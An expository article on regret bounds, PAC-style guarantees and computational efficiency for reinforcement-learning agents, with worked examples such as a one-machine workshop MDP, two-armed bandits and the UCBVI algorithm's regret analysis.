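# Performance guarantees for computationally bounded agents learning in unknown environments

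## Background: agents, environments, regret and computing time

A performance guarantee for a learning agent is a theorem that bounds how much less reward the agent can earn than one that already knew the environment. The theorem covers a stated set of environments, any of which the agent might face. Most such theorems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning by trial and error. Some come with an algorithm that an ordinary computer can run, but others allow unlimited computation, which makes them less useful than they first appear. For certain kinds of environment, there are proofs that no fast algorithm can achieve such a guarantee, given a standard assumption from complexity theory.

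### The interaction loop

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, then the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history, possibly at random. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

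*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a bird and three levers, each of which releases seeds with some fixed probability. The definition also allows more complicated levers, such as one that always releases seeds unless the bird stepped on it last time, in which case it releases them half the time.

A learner can infer very little about an environment with arbitrary memory, so most of the theory starts from a more restricted kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP the agent sees a state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The strange lever can be modelled as an MDP if the state records which lever the bird used last.

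A workshop with one machine can be modeled as an MDP small enough to solve on paper. The machine is either Good or Worn, and each day the agent either runs it or repairs it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | run | 4 | Good or Worn, even odds |
| Good | repair | 0 | Good |
| Worn | run | 1 | Worn |
| Worn | repair | 0 | Good |

### Planning in a known environment

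Planning means computing a good policy for a known environment, so it involves no learning. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there under the best policy, and it depends on how many days remain.

With one day left, the agent should run the machine, earning 4 if it is Good and 1 if it is Worn. With two days left and a Worn machine, running it twice earns 1 + 1 = 2, while repairing it and then running it earns 0 + 4 = 4, so the agent should repair it. With two days left and a Good machine, running it earns 4 today plus an even chance of 4 or 1 tomorrow, for an expected total of 6.5. The agent then needs only the two-day values to compute the three-day values, and so on for longer horizons.

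| Days left | Value of Good | Value of Worn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (run) | 1 (run) |
| 2 | 6.5 (run) | 4 (repair) |
| 3 | 9.25 (run) | 6.5 (repair) |

This backwards procedure is value iteration. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of landing in $s'$, the value with $k$ steps left is

$$V_k(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')\Big].$$

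An agent that took the larger immediate reward every day would never repair anything. Starting from Worn, it would earn a total reward of 3 over three days instead of 6.5.

Many problems have no last day, so the usual fix is to multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each day of delay, which keeps the total finite. With γ = 0.9, the machine is worth about 27.6 when Good and 24.8 when Worn, and the best policy is to run it when Good and repair it when Worn. Value iteration still works. RL Theory's lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* show that each sweep over the states multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so fifty sweeps starting from zero bring the machine's values within 0.15 of the truth. If the values are off by at most ε, the policy that acts on them loses at most 2γε/(1−γ), which is 18ε here.

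Each sweep covers every combination of state, action and next state, so with S states and A actions it takes on the order of S²A operations. For the workshop, that is eight table entries.

### Learning, and what it costs

When the agent does not know the probabilities, it has only a hypothesis class, the set of environments it treats as possible. It has to find out which of them it is in, and the rewards it receives while learning also count.

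The simplest case is the bandit, named after the slot machine. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a special MDP with single-step decisions. The agent chooses an arm, collects the payout and faces the same choice again. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.5, arm B pays 1 with probability 0.6, and the agent knows neither probability. The best policy is to always choose B, which earns 600 on average over 1,000 pulls.

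Regret is the expected reward of the best policy minus the expected reward of the learner. The literature has several variants, which differ mainly in what they compare the learner with. Each pull of A adds 0.1 to the regret, so a learner that chooses by coin toss every time has a regret of 50.

A learner might try each arm once and then always pull whichever gave the higher reward, breaking ties at random. It settles on the wrong arm 45% of the time, and its regret over 1,000 pulls is about 45, hardly better than guessing. Testing each arm 100 times first adds 10 to the regret through pulls of A, but it cuts the chance of a wrong choice to about 8% and the total regret to about 16. This is the trade-off between exploration, which gives up reward to gain information, and exploitation, which uses the information the learner already has.

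How much testing is right depends on how long the game lasts. In the table, n is the number of pulls.

| Tests of each arm | Regret over 1,000 pulls | Regret over 1,000,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45,000 |
| 100 | 16 | 7,700 |
| n^(2/3), i.e. 100 or 10,000 | 16 | 1,000 |

With any fixed number of tests, the learner has some chance of settling on the wrong arm and losing reward at the same rate forever, so its regret grows in proportion to n. Under the n^(2/3) rule, the average loss per pull falls from 0.016 to 0.001 and keeps falling as the game gets longer. This regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

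The n^(2/3) rule isn't especially efficient. With a million pulls and arms whose chances differ by 0.1, testing each arm 1,000 times would have been plenty, at a regret of about 100. But the agent does not know the difference in advance. If the chances differed by only 0.001, it would need millions of tests to tell the arms apart, though choosing the wrong one would also add less regret per pull.

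Regret in the workshop is calculated by the same subtraction. Suppose the machine starts Worn with three days to go, and the agent doesn't know whether its repair kit works or is useless. If the kit works, the best policy earns 6.5. If it is useless, the best policy runs the machine every day and earns 3. An agent that never tries the kit has regret 3.5 in the first environment and 0 in the second. An agent that tries it once, and goes back to running the machine if the repair fails, has regret 0 in the first and 1 in the second. No policy has zero regret in both, because the best first action differs. Trying the kit seems worthwhile here only because a failed repair wastes just one day. If it wrecked the machine for good, the agent would be in a trap, a state from which it can never make up the loss.

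### Fast and slow computation

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of size n, it takes at most about n^c steps for some fixed c. Complexity theorists use this as a rough definition of "fast". An algorithm that takes n^50 steps meets the definition but is too slow to use, yet the difference between polynomial and exponential time still matters in practice. At n = 60, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 3,600 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about a billion billion, which would take 36 years on a computer doing a billion steps a second.

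Value iteration takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be exponential in the length of the environment's description. A factory with 30 machines, each Good or Worn, has 2^30 states, about a billion, although a page of text may describe it completely. Environments with short, structured descriptions like this are called factored MDPs, and RL Theory describes planning in them as provably "very hard".

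Other problems look hard, although nobody has proved that they are. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The classic example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z" can each be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but n variables have 2^n settings, and no known polynomial-time method finds a satisfying one for every list that has one.

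A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The usual proof is a reduction, a polynomial-time translation of a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. For example, any list of m clauses over n variables can be translated into an environment that draws one clause at random at the start and hides it from the agent. The agent then sets the variables one by one, and at the end it receives 1 if its setting makes the hidden clause true and 0 otherwise.

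If some setting makes all the clauses true, a policy that follows it earns 1 every time. If none does, every setting leaves at least one clause false, and no policy can earn more than 1 − 1/m in expectation. So anyone who could always find the best policy for such environments in polynomial time could solve satisfiability by reading off that policy's setting and checking it against the clauses. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual lists of clauses are easy.

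Learning agents often use randomness, so results about them need an assumption that also covers randomised algorithms. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm which never answers yes when the correct answer is no, and answers yes with probability at least one half when the correct answer is yes. Running the algorithm twenty times reduces the chance of missing a yes to less than one in a million. NP ≠ RP is the assumption that some problems in NP have no such algorithm, which implies that no NP-hard problem has one. It is unproven, but most complexity theorists believe it.

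A computer can simulate the clause environment, including the hidden clause, and run a learning agent in it. Suppose the agent were guaranteed to earn reward close enough to the best possible to distinguish 1 from 1 − 1/m, after polynomially many steps of interaction and computing. The agent and simulator together would then be a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for satisfiability, so no such agent exists if NP ≠ RP.

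### Data and computation are separate costs

A learner needs both interactions with the environment and computing time, and a problem can require a lot of one but very little of the other. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a status report on a research programme in AI alignment, describes an environment in which the agent must type a secret string of bits and earns a reward only for the right one. With 20 bits, it needs about half a million attempts on average, and more computation doesn't reduce that number. Each attempt takes almost no computation, and once the agent knows the string, it has nothing left to plan. By contrast, an agent in the clause environment that is given the full list of clauses has nothing left to learn but still faces an NP-hard problem.

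An agent's sample complexity is the number of interactions it needs before it is, with high probability, within a chosen margin of the best policy. A related measure, query complexity, is the number of queries an algorithm must make about its input. RL Theory treats query complexity as a matter of information and notes that it is a lower bound on running time, because reading each answer takes at least one operation. For example, a planner working from a table with S states and A actions must read on the order of S²A entries in the worst case, since a single entry may be all that separates a good action from a useless one. A problem that needs little data can still need a great deal of computing.

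Much theoretical work studies either regret or computing time, but not both. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), for instance, improves on earlier regret bounds for two problems and explicitly sets computational efficiency aside. Studying the two separately is reasonable, but anyone who wants to run the agent needs to know that a regret bound doesn't limit its computing time.

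### Where the question comes from

William R. Thompson introduced the bandit problem in 1933, in a *Biometrika* article about medical trials. He was troubled that a trial would keep allocating treatments without regard to the evidence coming in about a drug. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush were studying how animals and people learn and had human subjects play a two-armed machine with unknown payouts. Computing time hardly matters in the simplest bandit problems, because a choice doesn't affect which options are available later.

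In MDPs it matters a lot, but for a long time the guarantees for general MDPs were asymptotic and did not mention it. Watkins's Q-learning algorithm of 1989, for example, converges to the right values if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but this guarantee doesn't specify how long convergence takes or how to explore in the meantime. The timeline *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* lists a 1993 analysis by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons of exploration in deterministic MDPs, followed by Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002, first presented in 1998), which shaped much of the later work. Kearns and Singh treated actions and computation time as two resources and looked for polynomial bounds on both, for an agent that acts in an unknown MDP without ever restarting. They noted that their algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit),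 requires that the agent can see the state and that there are few enough states to handle one by one.

Agent foundations, a strand of AI alignment research aimed at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, reached the same question from the opposite direction, starting with ideal agents and then having to make them realistic. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list "logical uncertainty" as a research topic, meaning uncertainty about things that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not had time to work out.

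*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that weighs every computable environment. It objects that no computer can run AIXI, and that AIXI is optimal only on average over possible worlds, while a real agent lives in one. It therefore asks for a frequentist guarantee, meaning that the agent should approach the best behaviour in every environment in its hypothesis class. Under its matching definition of learning, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact.

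The agenda's author is motivated by safety and wants to prove that an AI design is aligned within a mathematical model, because experiments without a theory behind them give little confidence about new domains and larger scales. The author grants that such a proof would not bring absolute confidence. It would still depend on the model's assumptions, which somebody would have to check against the system as built.

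## Stating a guarantee: what the agent is compared with and what it may compute

In the workshop, finding the regret took one subtraction because there were only three days and two possible environments. A theorem has to cover every environment in a hypothesis class, usually for horizons of any length. Such a theorem can be stated in several ways, some of which allow behaviour that most people would call failure.

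### Regret over T steps

Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and let $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}$ be the expectation when policy π acts in environment $e$. The regret over T steps is

$$R_T(\pi,e)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi',e}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

A worst-case guarantee is a bound $R_T(\pi,e)\le f(T)$ that holds for every environment $e$ in the hypothesis class. If $f$ is sublinear, the same guaranteed rate of learning holds in all of these environments.

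The comparison policy π′ is built for $e$ and has unlimited computing time. In the clause environment, for example, it plays a satisfying setting from the first round, however hard that setting is to find. Some theorems use a weaker comparator. *Online Sparse Linear Regression* (Foster, Kale and Karloff, 2016) studies a learner that predicts a number in each round after looking at only a few features, like a doctor who can order only a few tests per patient. The paper compares the learner with the best fixed linear rule that uses k features, and lets the learner look at slightly more than k.

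For problems with no last day, Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses discounted regret, which replaces the sum of rewards with

$$U_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t.$$

The factor 1−γ rescales the total so that the regret lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. The regret then behaves like an average loss per step, with 1/(1−γ) in place of T. The usual requirement is that the regret tends to zero as γ approaches 1. A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, meets this requirement in every member of the class.

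Kosoy proves a regret bound proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4) for an agent that can ask an adviser for help. At γ = 0.9999, the effective horizon is 10,000 steps and (1−γ)^(1/4) is 0.1, so the bound on total loss is a constant times 1,000 steps' reward. In the undiscounted setting, this would correspond to regret of order T^(3/4) over T steps. The algorithm needs γ in advance because its settings depend on it.

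### Counting mistakes

Regret adds up losses, so it can't distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, give the example of drug treatment, where rare severe complications and frequent mild side effects might add up to the same total. A sample complexity guarantee counts the mistakes instead. Suppose the environment restarts after each episode, and let Δ_k be the expected loss of the policy that the agent uses in episode k. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", if

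$$\Pr\big[\text{more than }N(\varepsilon,\delta)\text{ episodes have }\Delta_k>\varepsilon\big]\le\delta,$$

where N is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

The term "PAC" also refers to a slightly different guarantee. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, requires that after N episodes the algorithm output a policy that is within ε of optimal, with probability at least 1−δ. Losses during those N episodes don't count, which makes sense for a robot training in a simulator but much less sense for a doctor learning by treating patients.

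Three made-up learners show how far regret and mistake counts can come apart.

| Loss in episode k | Regret over 1,000,000 episodes | Episodes with loss above 0.05 | Loss tends to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 every time | 40,000 | none | no |
| 1 if k is a perfect square, otherwise 0 | 1,000 | infinitely many | no |
| 1/√k | about 2,000 | 399 | yes |

The learner that always loses 0.04 never loses more than ε = 0.05, but its regret is linear. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms behave like this, because they stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy. The learner that fails on perfect squares has the lowest regret in the table, but it keeps making the worst possible mistake, though less and less often.

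The learner with loss 1/√k avoids both problems. It meets a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which Dann and colleagues introduce. This criterion requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, the bound on the number of mistakes holds for every ε at once. They also give an algorithm that achieves Uniform-PAC in finite MDPs with restarts.

### Converting one guarantee into another

Suppose the regret over K episodes is at most √(CK), where C depends on the environment's size but not on K. The average loss per episode is then at most √(C/K), which falls to ε after

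$$K=\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. With C = 400 and ε = 0.1, that takes 40,000 episodes.

To get a single policy from this, the learner can pick one of the K policies it used, uniformly at random. The chosen policy's expected loss is ε, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it loses more than 10ε is at most 10%. To be 90% sure of a loss below 0.1, the learner therefore needs an average loss of 0.01, which takes 4 million episodes. This is a PAC guarantee in Steier's sense, but it does not bound the number of bad episodes over an infinite run, as the perfect-squares learner shows.

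Converting a PAC bound into a regret bound loses more. Suppose at most C/ε² episodes have a loss above ε, and no loss exceeds 1. The bad episodes contribute at most C/ε² to the regret and the others at most εT, where T now counts episodes. Choosing ε to minimise the sum gives regret of order T^(2/3). Dann and colleagues show that some PAC algorithms have regret that large, so the rate can't be improved. The conversion also gives this rate only for a T that matches the chosen ε. On longer runs, the learner may lose almost ε per episode forever.

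Uniform-PAC gives a better rate. If at most C/ε² episodes have a loss above ε for every ε, then the k-th largest loss is at most √(C/k), and adding these up gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\sqrt{C/k}\;\le\;2\sqrt{CT}.$$

With C = 100 and a million episodes, the bound is 20,000, while the PAC argument with the best choice of ε gives about 88,000.

However, Dann and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound and sublinear expected regret in all two-armed bandits. Suppose arm A is slightly better than arm B. A learner with a finite PAC bound will probably stop pulling B eventually. If B is changed to be slightly better than A, there is still some positive probability that the learner sees the same payouts from its few pulls of B, stops pulling it as before, and loses a fixed amount on every later pull. Its expected regret is therefore linear.

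Uniform-PAC avoids this because its regret bound holds only with probability 1−δ. With the remaining probability δ, the learner can lose the maximum every time, which adds as much as δT to the expected regret. If T is known, setting δ = 1/T reduces that addition to a constant, but the permitted number of mistakes then grows with the logarithm of T. A reader who sees "regret at most √T" therefore needs to know whether the bound holds in expectation or with high probability.

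### Averaging over a prior

All the guarantees so far apply to each environment separately. Bayesian regret is an average over the hypothesis class, weighted by a prior ζ:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi)=\sum_{e}\zeta(e)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,e).$$

A worst-case bound is automatically a Bayesian bound, since an average can't exceed the maximum. For the other direction, regret is never negative, so no single term of the sum can exceed the total. Hence

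$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,e)\le\frac{\mathrm{BR}(\pi)}{\zeta(e)}.$$

With N equally likely hypotheses, a bound on Bayesian regret implies a bound N times as large on the regret under each hypothesis, a step Kosoy uses. The larger bound can be worthless. With 1,000 hypotheses, a normalised Bayesian regret of 0.001 is compatible with the maximum regret of 1 under one of them.

The factor doesn't matter in the limit. If the class is countable and every member has positive prior weight, the normalised Bayesian regret tends to zero exactly when the normalised regret tends to zero in every member. If the Bayesian regret tends to zero, the inequality above shows that the regret in each member does too, because ζ(e) is fixed. For the converse, some finite set of environments carries at least 99% of the prior. If the regret vanishes in each of them, so does their contribution to the average, and the rest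 contribute at most 0.01 because normalised regret never exceeds 1. The same argument works for any share of the prior below 100%, so the average tends to zero.

But vanishing average regret in every environment is a weaker guarantee than a worst-case bound over the class. Suppose again that the agent must find a secret string of bits, but that the string now unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step and the class contains an environment for every finite string. An agent that tries the shortest strings first eventually finds the right one, so its average regret tends to zero in each environment. For any long horizon, though, some strings are short enough to type but far too long to guess in time. The agent misses nearly all the available reward in those environments, so no sublinear regret bound holds for the whole class.

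### Bayes-optimal agents

Given a prior, one can also ask for the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the prior, instead of a regret bound. This Bayes-optimal policy also has the lowest Bayesian regret, since the reward of the best policy in each environment doesn't depend on what the agent does. If any policy has vanishing Bayesian regret, so does the Bayes-optimal one. So if a countable class of environments is learnable and the prior gives every member positive weight, the Bayes-optimal policy learns the class.

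Bayes-optimality still makes sense when no useful regret bound exists. Kosoy describes a pair of environments with two actions, a and b. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes a, but taking b even once sends it permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. In the second, the actions are swapped. Whatever probability the agent gives to a on its first move, it expects to lose at least half of the possible reward in one of the two environments, so its worst-case regret is linear in the number of steps, T. But an agent that puts 90% of its prior on the first environment does best by always taking a. Its expected reward is then 0.9T, and its Bayesian regret of 0.1T is the lowest that this prior allows.

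Whether that is a good guarantee depends on the prior. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B always pays 1 with prior probability 1% and always pays 0 otherwise. Trying B once reveals which is the case. With T pulls to go, trying it first changes the expected total by

$$0.01\times0.5\,T-0.99\times0.5=0.005\,T-0.495-0.005+0.005,$$

that is, by 0.005T − 0.495, which is positive only if T is above 99. With 50 pulls to go, the Bayes-optimal agent never touches B, and if B does pay 1 it misses half the available reward. With 1,000 pulls to go, it tries B at once. A low-regret algorithm may test B more often than it needs to, and a regret bound tolerates that as long as the waste is small compared with T.

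Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is also usually computationally infeasible, even for classes that have fast algorithms with low regret. This is a good reason to prefer theorems about every policy with low regret over theorems about only the Bayes-optimal one.

### Regret that takes past mistakes as given

Asymptotic optimality is a guarantee without any rate. If $h_t$ is the history up to step t, and $V^{\pi}_e(h_t)$ is the discounted reward that policy π can expect from then on, the requirement is that in every environment of the class, with probability 1,

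$$V^{*}_e(h_t)-V^{\pi}_e(h_t)\to 0,$$

where $V^{*}_e(h_t)$ is the most that any policy could expect after the same history. An agent that acts at random for a billion steps and perfectly afterwards meets it. Uniform-PAC implies an episodic version, because Δ_k then tends to zero with probability at least 1−δ, and it also limits how many bad episodes come first.

Both values start from $h_t$, which includes all the agent's past mistakes. If those mistakes have destroyed its chances of doing well, the best policy from $h_t$ is no better than the agent's own, and the difference is zero.

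Many results divide time into episodes, and Kosoy points out that not all of them assume that the environment restarts. Some regret bounds without this assumption define the loss in each episode as the difference in performance between the learner and a policy that copied the learner in all previous episodes and acts optimally only in the current one.

Suppose the workshop's machine starts Worn and the repair kit wrecks it permanently, so that it earns nothing afterwards. The best policy never uses the kit and earns 1 a day. An agent that tries the kit on the first day earns 10,000 less than that policy over 10,000 days. If we instead divide the same days into ten-day episodes and compare the agent in each with the best policy from the state in which the episode begins, its regret in the first episode is 10. In each of the remaining 999 episodes its regret is zero, because the machine is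 wrecked and no policy could earn anything. Its total regret is 10 instead of 10,000.

According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve sublinear regret in this forgiving sense, for broad enough classes, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep exploring at random. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as examples where it isn't, when no simulation is faithful enough to train in. The strength of a regret guarantee therefore depends on whether the comparison policy starts from the beginning or from wherever the learner has ended up.

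### What counts as an efficient learner

None of these definitions limits computing time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, add a limit for robust bandits, in which each hypothesis specifies the environment only partly, but the definition makes sense for other learning problems too. It concerns a family of problems, each with a description φ of length |φ|. A learner is a randomised algorithm that takes φ and the history and outputs the next action. It is computationally efficient if it runs in time polynomial in |φ| and T, and if for some fixed α > 0

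$$R_T\le \mathrm{poly}(|\varphi|)\;T^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

Foster and colleagues used essentially the same standard ten years earlier. For example, regret of |φ|²√T meets this standard, but regret of 2^|φ|·√T does not. Kosoy and Pathak call a problem statistically efficient if some learner has merely sublinear regret, whatever its running time.

Requiring only sublinear regret and polynomial running time is almost no restriction, because a learner can put off a long computation until it has seen so much data that the computation time is polynomial in the amount of data. Each update then counts as fast, even though the learner has ignored most of what it saw. Eyraud explains this trick in a thesis on learning formal languages from examples, and it goes back to a 1989 paper by Leonard Pitt on the same subject. Pitt showed that every class of languages that a learner can identify in the limit is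 also learnable with polynomial-time updates.

The clause environment shows how this works for regret. Suppose there are n variables, the agent knows the list of clauses, and some setting satisfies all of them. In each round the agent plays any setting and tests one new setting against the clauses. It finds a satisfying setting within 2^n rounds and plays it from then on. Its regret is at most 2^n, which doesn't grow with T, so it is sublinear in T. Its running time per round is polynomial, even though finding a satisfying setting is NP-hard.

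The trick makes the computation count as fast only by making the interaction extremely long. With n = 40, the wait is up to 2^40 rounds, or about 10^12, which would take roughly 35,000 years at one round per second. An ordinary computer doing a billion operations a second could do 10^12 operations in under twenty minutes, so the agent would do far better to pause the interaction and compute.

Adding a polynomial factor in n does not fix the problem by itself. For example, the bound n·T/log₂T is a polynomial in n times a sublinear function of T, yet the waiting agent satisfies it for every n. When T is at most 2^n, log₂T is at most n, so the bound is at least T, which is the most the agent can lose. Beyond 2^n, the bound keeps growing while the regret stays constant.

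Requiring a power of T below 1 does rule out the waiting agent. Its regret at T = 2^n may be close to 2^n. For the bound to hold there with α = 1/2, the polynomial would have to reach about 2^(n/2), which is about a million at n = 40 and 10^12 at n = 80, and which eventually exceeds any polynomial in n. The definition also limits how much data the learner needs. If p is the polynomial, the average loss is at most ε once T reaches (p(|φ|)/ε)^(1/α), which is polynomial in |φ| and 1/ε. For regret n²√T with n = 40 and ε = 0.1, that is 256 million steps. Doubling n multiplies this number by 16, but it multiplies the waiting agent's delay by 2^40.

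One can still choose how to measure |φ|. Eyraud warns that an inefficient learner can pass as efficient if the descriptions are padded with redundancy. Kosoy and Pathak have a legitimate reason to use long descriptions for two of their parameters. Their regret bound grows with the range of the rewards, so they write an upper limit on that range in unary, which takes a thousand symbols for 1,000. Binary would take ten, and the regret could then be exponential in the length of the description.

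The stricter definition excludes some problems that have good regret bounds. For the prediction problem with few visible features, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √T. It keeps statistics for every set of k features, which means about 17 trillion sets for 100 features and k = 10. They also prove that no algorithm with polynomial time per round can achieve regret of order T^(1−α) for any α > 0, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm that is rarely wrong. But this is a worst-case result, and *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Online Sparse Linear Regression with Improved Regret Bound* (Li and Liao, 2025) gives a fast algorithm for data that satisfy a "compatibility condition".

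## Small environments with restarts

An agent that restarts after every episode cannot get permanently stuck, because each restart undoes whatever it did. If the environment is also an MDP with few enough states to list in a table, theorists know almost exactly how fast regret must grow. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and K the number of episodes, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. Regret is then at most HK, the largest possible total reward. The transition probabilities may differ from step to step within an episode, as they would if the workshop's machine wore out faster towards the end of the week.

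### Optimism: the UCBVI algorithm

The standard algorithm is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which comes from Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It runs ordinary value iteration on an estimated environment, with extra reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. For simplicity, suppose the agent knows the rewards and has to learn only the transition probabilities. Before each episode it goes through these steps:

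1. It counts how often it has taken action a in state s at step h, written $N_h(s,a)$, and how often each next state followed.
2. It takes the observed frequencies as its estimates $\hat P_h(s'|s,a)$ of the transition probabilities.
3. It computes a bonus $b_h(s,a)$, which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)}$.
4. It works backwards from the last step, computing

$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')+b_h(s,a),\;H-h+1\Big\},\qquad V_h(s)=\max_a Q_h(s,a).$$

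5. It then plays the episode, always choosing the action with the highest $Q_h$.

The cap H−h+1 is the most that any agent can earn from step h onwards, and an action the agent has never tried gets this value. In the workshop, an agent that has often run the Worn machine but never repaired it has a small bonus for running and the maximum value for repairing, so it tries the repair kit. Azar and colleagues assumed the same probabilities at every step and pooled the counts across steps, whereas the version above keeps separate counts for each step.

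### Why optimism keeps the regret small

The proof first shows, by induction backwards through the episode, that with high probability the agent's estimates $V_h$ are never below the true best values $V^*_h$. If the estimates for step $h+1$ are not too low, those for step $h$ can be too low only because of errors in the estimated probabilities, and the bonus is large enough to cover those errors.

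Now let $V^{\pi}_1$ be what the agent's policy really earns. Since $V_1\ge V^*_1$,

$$V^*_1-V^{\pi}_1\;\le\;V_1-V^{\pi}_1 .$$

The left side is the regret of the episode, which the agent can't compute because it doesn't know the best policy. The right side is the difference between the value of the agent's policy in its optimistic model and the value of that policy in the real environment. Each step the agent takes contributes the bonus plus an estimation error of about the same size to this difference. So the regret is large only if the agent visits state-action pairs with large bonuses, and each visit makes that pair's bonus smaller.

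To add up the bonuses, suppose they equal $c/\sqrt{n}$ on the n-th visit. A combination of step, state and action that the agent visits N times then contributes at most $2c\sqrt N$. There are HSA combinations and HK visits in total, and the sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so

$$\text{sum of bonuses}\;\le\;HSA\cdot 2c\sqrt{\frac{K}{SA}}\;=\;2cH\sqrt{SAK}.$$

A simple bonus sets c proportional to H, the range of the values, which gives regret of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$. Azar and colleagues reduce this by a factor of √H by basing the bonus on the estimated variance of the next state's value. By the law of total variance, these variances add up over an episode to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most H². Bounding each variance separately by H² would give a total of H³ per episode.

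The estimated probabilities and the estimated values come from the same data, so the usual bounds for averages of independent samples don't apply directly. UCRL2, an earlier optimistic algorithm for agents that never restart, instead bounds the error of each whole probability distribution, which adds a factor of √S to the regret bound. Azar and colleagues apply the usual bounds to the true values V*, which are fixed numbers, and handle the difference between V* and the estimated values separately. This difference adds a term to the regret bound that hardly grows with K but can be very large.

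### The best possible rate

For step-dependent probabilities, the regret of UCBVI is of order √(SAH³K) once K is large enough, ignoring logarithms. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved a matching lower bound: for every algorithm, there is an environment in which its regret is at least of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\;HK\big\}.$$

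The H³ in the regret bound can be derived from an environment that is equivalent to a bandit. Suppose the agent makes one important choice per episode: at which step in the first half to act, in which state, and with which action. Each combination leads, with probability about 1/2, to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and one combination has a slightly higher probability than the others. This is a bandit with about SAH arms and rewards of order H. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret on a bandit with n arms is at least of order √(nK) over K pulls, so here it is at least of order H·√(SAHK) = √(SAH³K).

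UCBVI reaches this rate only after many episodes, because of the extra term from the proof. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the number of episodes an algorithm needs before reaching the rate its burn-in cost in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. The table applies the formulas they collected to an environment with S = 20, A = 4 and H = 10, again without constants or logarithms.

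| Algorithm | Burn-in cost | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | about 10³⁷ episodes |
| UCBVI (2017) | S³AH³ | 32 million |
| UCBMQ (2021) | SAH⁵ | 8 million |
| MVP (2021) | S³AH | 320,000 |
| Modified MVP (2023) | none | optimal from the first episode |

Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in requirement mainly by finding a better proof. Their algorithm slightly modifies MVP, another optimistic algorithm. Like MVP, it re-estimates a transition probability only when the relevant count reaches a power of two, so each estimate changes at most about log₂K times. But it computes each new estimate from only the newest batch of data, where MVP uses all the data collected so far, and this makes the analysis easier. Because the estimates change so rarely, the new proof has to cover far fewer combinations of data and value estimates, and its bound matches the lower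 bound for every K, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the bounds mean for a million episodes

Dividing the bound by HK, the largest possible total reward, gives √(SAH³K)/(HK) = √(SAH/K). In the example, SAH is 800, so below 800 episodes the bound exceeds the largest possible reward and guarantees nothing. The bound falls to 10% of that reward at 80,000 episodes, about 2.8% at a million, and 1% at 8 million.

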